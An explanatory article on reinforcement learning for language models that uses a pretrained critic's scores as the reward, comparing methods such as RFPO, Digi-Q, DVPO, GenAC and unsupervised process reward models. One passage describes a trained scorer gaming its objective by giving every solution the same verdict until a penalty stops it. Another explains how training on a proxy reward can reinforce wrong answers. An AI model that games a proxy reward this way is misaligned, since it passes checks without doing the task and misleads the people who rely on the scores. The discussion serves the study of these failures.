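# Training a language model on a pretrained critic's ranking of its own reasoning

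## What does it mean to train a language model on a critic's ranking?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning improves the model by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics, the score usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known correct one. It can also come from a critic, a second neural network that has already learned to predict whether an attempt will succeed.

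Suppose the task is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are not divisible by 2 or 5. The model writes eight solutions. Five reach the correct answer, 400. Two reach 301 because they subtract the 499 even numbers and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999, which removes every multiple of 10 twice. The eighth works through a long list of cases and hits the length limit before giving an answer. The critic scores all eight without an answer key. It might give 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88 to four of the correct solutions, 0.41 to the unfinished one, 0.35 to the fifth correct solution, which rambles, and 0.10 and 0.07 to the two that end in 301. This ranking places one correct solution below the unfinished one. Training then makes the solutions near the top of the ranking more likely and those near the bottom less likely.

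In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this procedure on a four-billion-parameter model. Each training step used 128 maths problems with eight attempts at each, so the critic scored 1,024 attempts per step. They call the method Reward-Free Policy Optimization, which is a little misleading because the model does get a reward, just not one from outside.

### Policy, reward and value

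The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next. Write x for the problem and y₁, y₂, … yₙ for the tokens of a response y. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A trajectory, or rollout, is one response sampled from this distribution, including its reasoning and any answer, whether or not the response is complete. The reward R(x, y) is a number assigned to a trajectory, and training aims to raise its average, E[R(x, y)], over problems and responses. For maths problems, R is normally 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and a verifier assigns it only at the last token. The verifier Li and colleagues use takes the final boxed expression in the response, converts it to a standard form and compares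 it with the reference answer.

Three more quantities describe what happens between the first token and the last. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define them for text generation. The state s is the problem together with everything written so far, and the action a is the next token. When the only reward comes at the end, the definitions reduce to these:

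- State value: V(s) = E[R | s], the expected final reward if the policy carries on from s.
- Action value: Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a], the expected final reward if the policy writes a next and then carries on.
- Advantage: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), how much better a is than what the policy would do on average at that point.

In the counting problem, suppose a solution has just subtracted 499 and 199, and the policy reaches the right answer from there six times in ten, so V is 0.6. If the policy next writes "add back the multiples of 10", its chance of success might rise to 0.97, an advantage of +0.37. If it writes "so the answer is 301", the chance drops to about 0.01, an advantage of −0.59.

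Swings of that size do occur. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, estimated V at points in real solutions by sampling continuations from each point and counting how many succeeded. In one solution, the chance of success fell by 0.992 across a single false claim, "The only solution is x=0". In another, a correct step in a counting argument raised it by 0.430. V is a property of the policy, and a critic's output is only an estimate of it. At the false claim, the critic examined in *TPPO* predicted a rise of 0.036.

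V also depends on the policy. A weak model may have almost no chance of finishing a half-written proof that a strong model would nearly always complete. This is presumably why general ability isn't enough to make a good critic. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), which trains critics that reason in words before giving a number, reports that GPT-5 predicted values poorly when it didn't know enough about the policy.

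### Why the two kinds of value nearly coincide for text

In reinforcement learning generally, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average runs over all the next states that the environment might return. (A discount factor often multiplies the second term; for maths training it is usually 1.) Besta, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models*, apply this to reasoning, with a whole reasoning step as the action. Appending a step to a text has exactly one possible result, the old text with the new step on the end. So the average is over a single case, the immediate reward is zero until the end, and what remains is

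Q(s, a) = V(s followed by a)

The value of an action is the value of the text with that action appended. The advantage is therefore V(s followed by a) − V(s), the change in the chance of success when a is added to s. A critic that has learned only V can still compare candidate next steps by appending each one to s separately and scoring the result.

The word "nearly" covers two technicalities. First, no reward remains after the last token, so the formal definitions give the final state a value of zero, while the action value of the last token is R. Besta and colleagues note that state values are often ill-defined at the end and that rewards may take their place during training. The critics discussed here follow that convention, so their score for a finished text is an estimate of R. Second, training may penalize the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is a fixed earlier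 copy of itself. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the equation for that case, which has an extra term proportional to the log-probability of the new token under the reference policy. That term can be computed exactly, so it adds no uncertainty.

The result of an action can be uncertain when the model acts on something other than its own text. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent that operates an Android phone. The agent sees a screenshot and outputs a command such as "click (0.8, 0.2)", where the numbers are screen coordinates. A pop-up may then appear, or a page may load only halfway. If the click leads nine times in ten to a page worth 0.8 and otherwise to a pop-up worth 0.5, its action value, or Q, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Scoring the current screen can't produce that figure, because the next screen doesn't exist yet. *Digi-Q* therefore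 trains a critic to estimate Q directly. The critic ranks several candidate commands for the same screen without executing any of them, and the policy learns to imitate the highest-ranked one.

They also note that if the critic's representation of the screen leaves out what a click would do, the critic can degenerate into a critic for V, which scores the screen and ignores the command. Every candidate then gets the same score, so the language model has no ranking to learn from.

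### Why the score can stand in for a reward

During its own training a critic sees many trajectories together with their final rewards, and it adjusts its output at each token to bring it closer to the reward that the trajectory eventually got. The usual measure of closeness is squared error, as in *S3AC* (2026), a recent method whose critic learns from the verifier's final reward before the policy's training begins. Take all the occasions on which the text so far looks a certain way to the critic, and suppose that a fraction p of them end in success. If the critic outputs v on each, its average error is

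p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on v, so the error is smallest at v = p. Fitting a critic to outcomes of 0 and 1 therefore moves its estimates towards the probability of success. Every token in a trajectory has the same target, but the estimates can differ from token to token because the fraction of texts that go on to succeed depends on the point they have reached.

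A critic with unlimited data and a perfect fit would reach this result. Real critics fall short of it, but a critic can rank attempts well even when its scores are poor probability estimates.

The score's meaning changes slightly once a trajectory is complete. Halfway through a solution, a value of 0.7 partly reflects chance, since the policy might continue well or badly. At the end, nothing remains to be sampled. The answer is either 400 or it isn't, and a perfect critic would output exactly 1 or 0, as the verifier does. A score of 0.93 at that point reflects the critic's uncertainty: of the finished solutions in its training that looked like this one, about 93 in 100 were correct. An outcome reward model, a network trained to judge whether a complete solution is right, outputs the same kind of quantity. The critic can also score an unfinished solution, as a forecast.

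The critic's score is on the right scale and tends to be high when the true reward is high, so it can replace that reward in training. It then becomes a proxy, a quantity that training optimizes in place of the real goal. Li and colleagues call their own reward a proxy. The score is tied to correctness only through the resemblance between new solutions and the ones the critic learned from, and the policy's solutions keep changing during training.

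### The critic's usual job

Critics are a standard part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of this training, but there they do something more modest. The reward comes from outside, from a verifier or from human judgements, and the critic provides a baseline to subtract from it. With the settings common in maths training, the advantage estimate for each token is

A = R − V(s)

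If the critic estimates a 0.9 chance of success on a problem, a correct solution scores only +0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. If the estimate is 0.1, a correct solution scores +0.9 and a wrong one −0.1. This makes the updates less noisy, since the policy gets little credit for solving problems it nearly always solves.

The baseline has no effect on the average direction of the update. Han and Hu show that when the same number is subtracted from the reward of every possible response, the resulting changes to the update cancel exactly, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. Even a critic that output 2 for every text would leave the expected update unchanged, though it would add far more noise. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) cover the general case in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Their method has a setting, λ, that controls how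 far the critic's later forecasts replace the observed rewards. At λ = 1 the forecasts replace none of the rewards, so the critic's errors cause no bias. Below 1 the forecasts partly replace the rewards, so an inaccurate critic pushes the policy in a wrong direction on average. Even at λ = 0, the true reward still enters at the last token.

Replacing R with the critic's score removes that last anchor too. The advantage is now r̂ − V(s), where r̂ is a reward computed from the score of the whole trajectory. Li and colleagues use one network with fixed weights for both terms. An error in V(s) is as harmless as before, but an error in r̂ can reinforce wrong solutions. If the critic gives 0.9 to a solution that ends in the wrong answer, 301, training makes that solution more likely, and sampling a thousand more like it only repeats the mistake. Schulman and colleagues call bias more pernicious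 than noise because more data averages noise away, while a biased update can settle on a poor policy however much data there is.

Many recent systems have dropped the critic and use the average reward across attempts at the same problem as the baseline. Others have improved the critic but still use it to assign credit. *Bringing Value Models Back*, for example, keeps training its critic alongside the policy so that its estimates keep up as the policy changes. According to Li and colleagues, all the earlier efforts to repair the critic that they survey used it this way and still took the reward from an external source.

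### What "without ground-truth labels" means

A ground-truth label is a trusted record of whether a trajectory is correct, usually from a verifier or a person. Training a policy without these labels means only that none are used while its weights are being updated.

Labels are used before this training starts. Li and colleagues trained their critic on roughly 560,000 trajectories that a verifier had marked, and used another 512 marked trajectories to set the score above which an attempt counts as a success. The same training run also produced their starting policy. The verifier later marked the policy's answers to competition problems every ten steps to measure progress, but these marks weren't used to update the weights. Most critics are also trained on labels, though the labels need not come from an answer key. In *Digi-Q*, they came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged whether a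 phone agent had completed its task.

This separates the method from approaches that use no labels at any stage, such as rewarding the most common answer or the model's own confidence. In the counting problem, a majority vote would have picked 400. If five of the policy's eight solutions had failed to account for the multiples of 10, the vote would have rewarded 301. A critic trained on marked solutions might still have scored those five low.

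The attraction of training on a critic's ranking is mostly practical. A verifier needs a reference answer for every training problem, and for many tasks nobody has written one. Human judgements and step-by-step marking each require their own annotation project. Bai and colleagues point out that when an agent works on a device or deals with people, every interaction uses resources, so even finding out what an action leads to takes a lot of them. In arithmetic, comparing 301 with 400 takes almost no effort once the answer key exists. This makes maths convenient for testing the method, but poorly suited to showing how much checking it could save.

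Having to wait for an answer is a drawback even in maths. A verifier has nothing to compare until the model gives an answer, and on long problems, generating the text takes up most of the computing time. In the main label-free runs of Li and colleagues, 26 to 29 per cent of training attempts hit the length limit, and the critic scored them at their last token.

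## How is the critic trained, and which labels does that use?

A critic learns from earlier attempts labelled by how they turned out. Methods for training one differ mainly in whether the labels come from a verifier, another model, human preferences, or the language model itself.

### Regression on final outcomes

Li and colleagues built the critic for Reward-Free Policy Optimization (RFPO) in the most direct way. They ran ordinary PPO with a verifier for 800 steps and kept the critic that PPO trains along the way. This critic starts as a copy of the language model in which a new layer, outputting a single number, takes the place of the layer that predicts the next token. Its loss is the squared error against the final reward, averaged over every token t of every trajectory:

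L = mean of (V(x, y₁ … yₜ) − R)²

Only the critic was trained for the first 30 steps, so that the policy would not learn from a critic whose output was still noise. The first 500 steps used 64 problems each and the last 300 used 128, with eight attempts per problem, for a total of 500 × 64 × 8 + 300 × 128 × 8 = 563,200 trajectories. A verifier marked each one. Li and colleagues took their starting policy from step 700 and their critic from step 800, so the critic had already learned from slightly later versions of the policy than the one it would score first.

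They followed the critic's progress with explained variance, which compares the spread of its errors with the spread of the outcomes:

explained variance = 1 − Var(R − v) / Var(R)

Here v is the critic's score. The explained variance is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for a critic that gives every attempt the same score. For the eight solutions to the counting problem, five of which were correct, the outcomes have a variance of 0.234 and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.077, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.077/0.234, or about 0.67. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the rambling correct solution that scored 0.35 and the unfinished one that scored 0.41.

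In the RFPO run, explained variance began at −32, meaning that the variance of the errors was 33 times that of the outcomes. The new output layer started with random weights, and its average prediction was −5.5, although outcomes are only ever 0 or 1. By step 800, explained variance had reached about 0.55. Even an ideal critic can't reach 1 when early tokens are included, because the outcome is still partly open at that point. When Li and colleagues measured explained variance on only the last token of each trajectory, the same critic reached 0.70.

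Explained variance takes no extra work to record, and across nine checkpoints it was strongly correlated with the critic's ability to rank attempts at the same problem. All nine came from one training run, though, and both quantities tend to improve with training, so the correlation isn't surprising. Adding 5 to every score also leaves explained variance unchanged, since a constant has no variance. The network doesn't restrict scores to between 0 and 1 either. More than half fell outside that range at step 300, and about 8 per cent still did at step 800. This is one reason Li and colleagues had to calibrate the critic before using it as a reward.

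The 800 steps took 901 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), plus 38 for validation. A later label-free run of 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours, 107 fewer than the 388 for PPO with a verifier. If the first run had produced only the critic, it would take eight or nine label-free runs to make up for the GPU-hours it used. But the first run also produced the starting policy, which the PPO comparison needed too, so the fair number of runs is lower.

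### Did the critic already know the answers?

Li and colleagues name only one source of problems for reinforcement learning, a set of about 17,000 called DAPO-Math-17k, and do not mention holding any of it back from the critic. The critic's training drew 70,400 problems from this set, which is about four passes through it and about 33 marked attempts per problem. The second stage, which uses no labels, drew another 38,400 over 300 steps. Unless that stage used a separate portion of the set, the critic had already seen marked attempts at nearly every problem it later scored.

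After 33 marked attempts at the counting problem, a critic with four billion parameters could simply have learned that solutions to this problem that end in 400 get a reward. To that extent, its weights would encode the answer key, and the "label-free" stage would be reusing the old labels. This is an inference from the set-up.

The critic also separated good attempts from bad ones in long solutions that had not yet given an answer, so memorized final answers can't be the whole explanation. But it could have memorized intermediate results too, so this evidence doesn't rule out memorization.

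The objection doesn't affect the policy's results on competition problems, because those tests used other problems and a real verifier. But the critic's reliability remains untested on training problems that never had a known answer, which are the problems where the method would save labels. Training the critic on half of the problems and running the label-free stage on the other half would test this. *Bringing Value Models Back* does use separate problems, 12,800 to prepare its critic and another 25,600 to train the policy, but a verifier supplies the reward throughout.

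### Temporal-difference learning on stored data

Bai and colleagues had far fewer trajectories for their phone agent: a stored collection of 1,296 for web-shopping tasks and 1,008 for general ones. To get more out of each trajectory, their method, Digi-Q, uses temporal-difference learning. The target for one step is then the critic's own estimate for the next step, and the final outcome enters only where the trajectory ends. Two networks learn together, one for Q and one for V:

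L_Q = mean of (Q(s, a) − [r + γ · V̄(s′)])²

L_V = mean of (V(s) − Q̄(s, a′))²

The discount factor γ slightly reduces the weight of later rewards. The action a′ is one the current policy would choose at s, so V(s) moves towards the average Q of the policy's own choices. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks. Without these copies, each network's training target would change whenever the other network changed.

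Suppose an agent searches for a product, reaches the right results page and then taps the wrong item. Regression on the final outcome would give the search a target of 0. Under the temporal-difference loss, the search's target is the value of the results page, which may be high because other stored trajectories reached the same kind of page and succeeded. The critic can therefore learn from a failed session that the search was good. Bai and colleagues compared the two losses by training a second critic on final outcomes alone. Agents trained with that critic completed 37.5 per cent of unseen shopping tasks, compared with 58.0 per cent for agents trained with the temporal-difference critic.

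The method's weakness is that it also spreads errors. If the critic overrates one screen, it learns to overrate the screens that lead to it. When a whole vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) was trained this way, more computation eventually made the critic worse. Bai and colleagues therefore froze the vision-language model and trained only a small network on top of its internal features, with about 1 per cent of the parameters.

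Training on frozen features can't fix the problem described earlier, in which the critic scores the screen and ignores the command. Bai and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the vision-language model before freezing it, using labels that require no human or model judgement. For each stored step, a program compares the screenshots before and after the action. The label is 1 if they differ by more than a threshold and 0 otherwise. The model learns to predict this label from the first screenshot and the action. A large change isn't the same as progress, since a pop-up also changes the screen, but the model has to take account of where the tap lands to predict changes. Without this phase, the agents completed 31.9 per cent of the shopping tasks, not far above the 25.0 per cent completed by the agent that had collected the data.

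Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the success labels, so no person had to mark the sessions, but the critic learns any systematic mistake in those labels. The final tests used the same kind of automatic judgement, so they could miss such a mistake too.

### Preference data

For many tasks, such as writing advice, no program can decide whether a response is correct, and the labels are usually preferences between two responses. The standard pipeline first trains a reward model on these preferences to score complete responses. PPO then trains a critic alongside the policy, with the reward model supplying the final reward. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), which skips the reward model, trains a critic directly on the preferences, and then freezes the critic.

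In the simplest version, the preferred response in each pair gets a reward of +1 and the other gets −1. A critic trained on these labels with squared error moves towards predicting 2p − 1, where p is the share of similar texts that were preferred in their comparisons. A decent response still gets −1 if its rival was better, so this value is only an approximate measure of quality. The critic can also be trained on scores from annotators or an existing reward model. With the same data and base model, critics trained on the ±1 labels picked the better of two responses 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those trained on a reward model's scores.

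The critic has an unusual extra input, τ, a sample of questions and answers produced by the policy whose prospects it should estimate. The samples concern other questions, and their purpose is to show how capable the policy is and how it tends to write. The loss is again a temporal-difference error:

L = mean of (r + γ · Q(τ, s′, a′) − Q(τ, s, a))²

Here a′ is the next token in the stored response, r is zero until the last token, and Huang and colleagues set γ to 1. The input τ is meant to let one frozen critic work for many policies. Values depend on the policy, so a critic without τ could at best give an average over the policies in its data.

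### Is a pretrained critic equivalent to a reward model plus a critic?

Huang and colleagues argue that training a value model directly on preference data loses no information compared with the standard two-stage pipeline. People supply no further judgement once the preference data are fixed. The reward model learns only from those preferences, and in the second stage the critic learns only from the reward model. Huang and colleagues therefore call the two approaches "informationally equivalent".

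They support this with a lemma. Let D be the stored data, Q^π the true action value under the current policy π, Q_R the estimate obtained through the reward model, and Q_ψ the pretrained critic. The lemma makes three assumptions:

- On D, the reward model is within ε_R of the true reward.
- On the same distribution, both Q_R and Q_ψ are within ε_Q of Q^π.
- No new rewards arrive during training.

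It concludes that the policy updates computed from the two estimates differ by at most κ(ε_R, ε_Q), which shrinks to zero as the errors do.

If two estimates each lie within 0.05 of the same true value, they lie within 0.1 of each other. Subtracting the same baseline from both leaves that gap unchanged, so the resulting advantages also differ by at most 0.1. A policy update is an average of advantages, each multiplied by the direction that makes its token more likely. The two updates therefore differ by at most 0.1 times the average size of those directions.

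The assumptions bound the errors on the stored data, but the update averages over texts that the current policy generates. When the policy generates something unlike the stored responses, the assumptions don't bound the errors there, and the conclusion no longer follows. The proof fills this gap by assuming "sufficient coverage" of states and actions. No text dataset can literally provide that, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The argument therefore depends on the critic's ability to generalize from the stored texts to new ones, which the lemma assumes but doesn't establish.

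The critic based on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model picked the better response 68.1 per cent of the time on held-out responses from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for training, and 63.3 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF, another preference dataset. A version based on Mistral 7B fell from 64.5 to 60.8 per cent. The Llama critic lost roughly a quarter of its margin over chance (50 per cent) when the prompts changed. It still did better than a critic trained during PPO, which scored 60.6 and 57.5 per cent on the same two tests. That comparison somewhat favours the pretrained critic, because a PPO critic learns to predict results for its own policy's responses and the tests used responses from other sources. Neither test measured accuracy on text from a policy trained using the critic.

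A second difficulty is that Q^π changes whenever the policy does. A frozen Q_ψ can stay within ε_Q of Q^π only if τ conveys every change that matters. The lemma includes τ in the state to simplify the notation, so it does not address whether a few sample answers are enough to convey those changes.

The word "informationally" also covers both human judgements and information about the current policy. Neither route receives new human judgements. But a reward model can score text that didn't exist when the preferences were collected, and an online critic learns from those scores how the current policy's half-finished responses tend to turn out. The stored data can't contain that information for a policy that doesn't exist yet. This advantage is limited because the reward model may itself be wrong about unfamiliar text. Huang and colleagues accept much of this in their discussion of limitations,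 where they write that DVPO needs adequate coverage, that a fixed critic may fail when conditions change a lot, and that occasionally refreshing it with new preferences might help.

The lemma establishes that any two accurate estimates lead to similar updates, regardless of how they were obtained, so it gives no reason to expect a pretrained critic's estimates to be accurate.

### Critics that reason before they score

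All the critics described so far read a text once and output a number. *Bringing Value Models Back* argues that this design limits them. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of computations in sequence. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no network of fixed depth can represent those functions exactly unless its width grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. Letting the network write intermediate steps removes this limit because each new token allows another round of computation.

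The constructed problems are worst cases, and nobody has shown that predicting success in maths is one of them. The paper therefore adds an experiment in which critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the success of one fixed policy, with ten training runs at each size. The larger one-shot critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied a lot between runs at every size.

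Results from the RFPO critic make the limit look less firm. That critic is a one-shot network with four billion parameters, and its explained variance on complete trajectories rose from 0.47 at step 100 to 0.70 at step 800. The scaling experiment trained its one-shot critics for at most 200 steps. Its measurements were mostly on partial trajectories, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but longer training may well bring some of the improvement that adding parameters did not.

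The alternative, called Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), is a language model that examines a partial solution in words and then gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which a program divides by ten. The prompt also tells it the policy's size and recent average reward. Because its estimate v̂ is now part of a sampled text, the critic learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

1 − (r − v̂)²

where r is the verifier's mark on the finished solution. The expected value of this reward is highest when v̂ equals the probability of success, so the critic has the same target as in ordinary regression.

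The critic is trained in two stages before the policy starts to learn. First it imitates assessments that GPT-5 wrote for partial solutions to 12,800 problems. Then it is trained on the same problems for 100 steps of 1,024 trajectories, or 102,400 verifier marks. The researchers measured the critic's squared error against success rates estimated by finishing each partial solution 16 times. Before training, the error was 0.299. Imitating GPT-5 reduced it to 0.137, close to GPT-5's own 0.129, and training on the verifier's marks reduced it to 0.051. A critic trained only on the marks reached 0.056, so nearly all of the accuracy comes from these ground-truth labels. The imitation stage mostly keeps the length of the critic's reasoning steady.

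On the kind of problem the policy works on, the GenAC critic's error was about a fifth lower than a one-shot critic's, but each training step takes roughly 2.1 times as much computation as in ordinary PPO. With only 11 possible scores, such a critic would also produce many ties if it had to rank eight attempts at one problem. Ties matter less in GenAC, which uses the critic's estimates only as a baseline.

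### Scorers that need no correctness labels

A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, and under one mathematical reading those probabilities are a Q-function. Suppose that a policy maximizes reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, and that β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy then satisfies

π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

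so β · log π(a | s) is exactly the advantage of token a. Rafailov and colleagues use this relation in the other direction in *From r to Q*. Any language model is the best policy for some reward, and its outputs before they become probabilities can serve as the Q-function for that reward.

This sounds like a critic that needs no labels, but the reward in question need not have anything to do with correctness. Adding up the implied rewards over a whole response y to a problem x makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

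total reward = β · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + V(x)

The last term is the same for every attempt at a problem, so the ranking depends only on how much more likely a response is under the model than under the reference policy. If the two are identical, the ratio is 1 everywhere and all attempts tie. Training has to change the model before it can rank attempts, and the ranking then reflects whatever that training rewarded. In *From r to Q*, this was human preference. As Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, other versions train the ratio on marked final answers and read step-by-step values from it. The formula assigns credit to individual tokens, but it doesn't supply the labels needed for training.

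Gadetsky and colleagues themselves try to do without correctness labels altogether. Their starting point is that a language model can judge a step of reasoning if someone asks it to. They place a "+" after each step of a solution up to a suspected mistake and a "−" after the mistake itself, and then look up how probable the model finds each of these marks. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the two probabilities after a given step, the score for the claim that step j contains the first mistake is

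S(j) = log p₁⁺ + log p₂⁺ + … + log pⱼ₋₁⁺ + log pⱼ⁻

If a five-step solution to the counting problem omits the multiples of 10 in step 3, the claim j = 3 should get the highest score. A sixth option, with a "+" after every step, means that the solution has no mistakes.

The model judges solutions more reliably when it sees several together, so the method joins about 13 of them into one text and adds up their scores. A second network, the unsupervised process reward model (uPRM), then learns to propose the mistake positions that make this joint score high. It starts from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the same model that supplies the probabilities. The solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset in which people had labeled individual steps, but Gadetsky and colleagues discarded those labels.

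After a run of solutions with identical verdicts, the model tends to predict the same verdict for the next one. Judging every solution flawless, or every first step wrong, therefore earned a good joint score regardless of the mathematics, and training would have reinforced this. A penalty counters it by applying once such verdicts make up more than about three quarters of a batch. With the penalty, the trained network found mistakes more often than the original model did when judging solutions one at a time. On flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, it located the first mistake in 34 per cent of cases, up from 19.

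The procedure's only source of information is Qwen's own judgment, so if Qwen treats subtracting 499 and 199 as the whole calculation, nothing in the procedure will correct it. Labels may also have shaped that judgment. Gadetsky and colleagues say that Qwen's earlier training used no labels on individual steps, which leaves open whether it used labels on final answers.

A uPRM also differs from a critic in that it judges whether the steps so far are correct, while a critic predicts how the attempt will end. A correct step that leads to a dead end should get a high score from a uPRM and a low score from a critic, and a mistake that the policy nearly always corrects should get the reverse. For a finished solution the two questions are nearly the same, and Gadetsky and colleagues rank complete attempts by the uPRM's score for the last step.

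| Critic or scorer | Training target | Source of labels | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFPO, Li and colleagues | Final reward, at every token | Verifier with an answer key | 563,200 trajectories, plus 512 for calibration |
| Digi-Q, Bai and colleagues | Reward plus the estimated value of the next screen | Gemini 1.5 Pro's verdicts; a program's comparison of screenshots for the first phase | 1,296 shopping and 1,008 general trajectories, with a verdict at each step |
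| DVPO, Huang and colleagues | Reward plus the estimated value at the next token, given samples from the policy | Preferences, annotators' scores or a reward model's scores | No total given |
| GenAC, *Bringing Value Models Back* | Final reward, predicted in words as a number from 0 to 10 | Verifier; GPT-5's written assessments for the first stage | 102,400 trajectories before the policy's training and 204,800 during it |
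| Language-model probabilities, Rafailov and colleagues | Whatever the model's earlier training rewarded | Human preferences | None beyond that training |
| uPRM, Gadetsky and colleagues | Joint plausibility of the proposed first mistakes | The model's own probabilities for "+" and "−" | None |

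## Can a critic tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem?

A critic can lower its training error by recognizing that a problem is hard and giving every attempt at it a low score, or by recognizing which attempts have gone wrong. Only the second helps to rank a policy's samples, since they all answer the same problem.

### Pooled and within-problem AUC

The usual measure of ranking is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

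Pooled AUC compares correct and incorrect attempts from the whole collection, so the two attempts in a pair usually come from different problems. Within-problem AUC compares only attempts at the same problem, then averages over all the problems that have both correct and incorrect attempts. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) uses this definition and gives each problem equal weight. The counting problem has five correct and three incorrect solutions, which make 15 pairs. The critic ranks 14 of them correctly, and its only error is placing the rambling correct solution below the unfinished one, so its AUC on that problem is 14/15, or 0.93.

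The two measures can come far apart. Suppose a policy makes ten attempts at an easy problem and gets nine right, and the critic gives all ten a score of 0.9. The policy then makes ten attempts at a hard problem and gets one right, and the critic gives all ten a score of 0.1. Ten correct and ten incorrect attempts make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the correct attempt is at the easy problem and the incorrect one at the hard problem. The critic orders all of these correctly.
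- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same problem. They tie, so they count as 9.
- In one pair, the correct attempt is at the hard problem and the incorrect one at the easy problem. The critic gets this pair wrong.

The pooled AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The within-problem AUC is 0.5 because every pair within a problem is a tie, so the critic's scores don't distinguish correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem.

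Calibration and explained variance, two other common measures, don't reveal the failure either. The scores are perfectly calibrated, since 90 per cent of the attempts that score 0.9 are right and 10 per cent of those that score 0.1 are right. The explained variance is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, close to the 0.67 for the critic that ranked the counting solutions well.

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compared six ways to predict whether a program is correct without running it. Predictors fitted on one collection of programming tasks kept much of their accuracy on another, but largely because they picked out the problems on which the model tends to fail. Their ability to rank programs written for the same problem was limited. One of the six methods measures how much a model's solutions to a problem differ from one another, which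 gives a single score per problem, so it can't rank the attempts at all.

Pooling attempts from several policies can also inflate a critic's score. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a predictor can assign the same difficulty to every task and still get a high AUC, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. A fair test of a critic therefore has to compare attempts by the same policy at the same problem.

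### The case against critics

The best-known evidence against critics comes from *VinePPO*, in which Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) examined critics from ordinary PPO training, mainly with DeepSeekMath 7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted the successes. They called a critic's estimate accurate if it was within 0.05 of that value. Accuracy started low and rose to about 65 per cent.

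The critic did worse at ranking. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the critic scored the best one highest. A random choice would be right about one time in five. The critic stayed close to that for most of training and improved only slightly. Its estimates were also less accurate towards the end of solutions. The researchers suggest that early steps resemble the critic's training data, so it can rely on memory, while later steps are more varied and it generalizes less well to them.

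Explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9 throughout, which suggested that the critic was well trained. But as the example with two problems shows, a critic can explain most of the variation in outcomes and still be unable to tell one next step from another if most of that variation is between problems.

Their alternative, VinePPO, replaces the critic with sampling. The policy finishes each partial solution nine times, a verifier marks the results, and the average mark serves as that partial solution's value. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two thirds of the time with the larger one. It also identified the best of the five next steps far more reliably than the critic did, which shows that the critic was missing real differences. Most steps hardly change the chance of success, but if the "best" step had been best only by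 luck, nine samples wouldn't have found it either.

But the test covered single steps, often no longer than a line. A method that trains on a ranking of whole attempts gives the critic an easier task.

### Ranking whole attempts

Li and colleagues tested critics on whole attempts. They saved nine critics, 100 steps apart, and ten versions of the policy from the PPO run that produced their frozen critic. Each policy made 32 attempts at each of the same 512 problems, and every critic scored all of them. Depending on the policy, 323 to 360 of the problems had both correct and incorrect attempts.

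The frozen critic's AUC, averaged over the ten policies, was 0.960 pooled and 0.837 within problems. Ranking shorter attempts higher gives a within-problem AUC of 0.583, so the critic measured much more than length. Between 19 and 54 per cent of attempts hit the length limit, and few of those were correct, which made problems with both finished and unfinished attempts easier to rank and raised the critic's score. On finished attempts alone, its within-problem AUC was 0.746. Given one right and one wrong finished solution to the same problem, it scored the wrong one higher about a quarter of the time.

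The frozen critic's better result can't be mainly due to more training. Kazemnejad and colleagues' PPO runs on competition problems used about half a million attempts, close to the 563,200 used to train the frozen critic. Even the critic that Li and colleagues saved after 100 training steps had a within-problem AUC of 0.765. A likelier explanation is that the frozen critic had to compare whole attempts, while the earlier critics had to compare single steps, although the models and the length of the solutions also differed. Nobody has tested the frozen critic on comparing five next steps.

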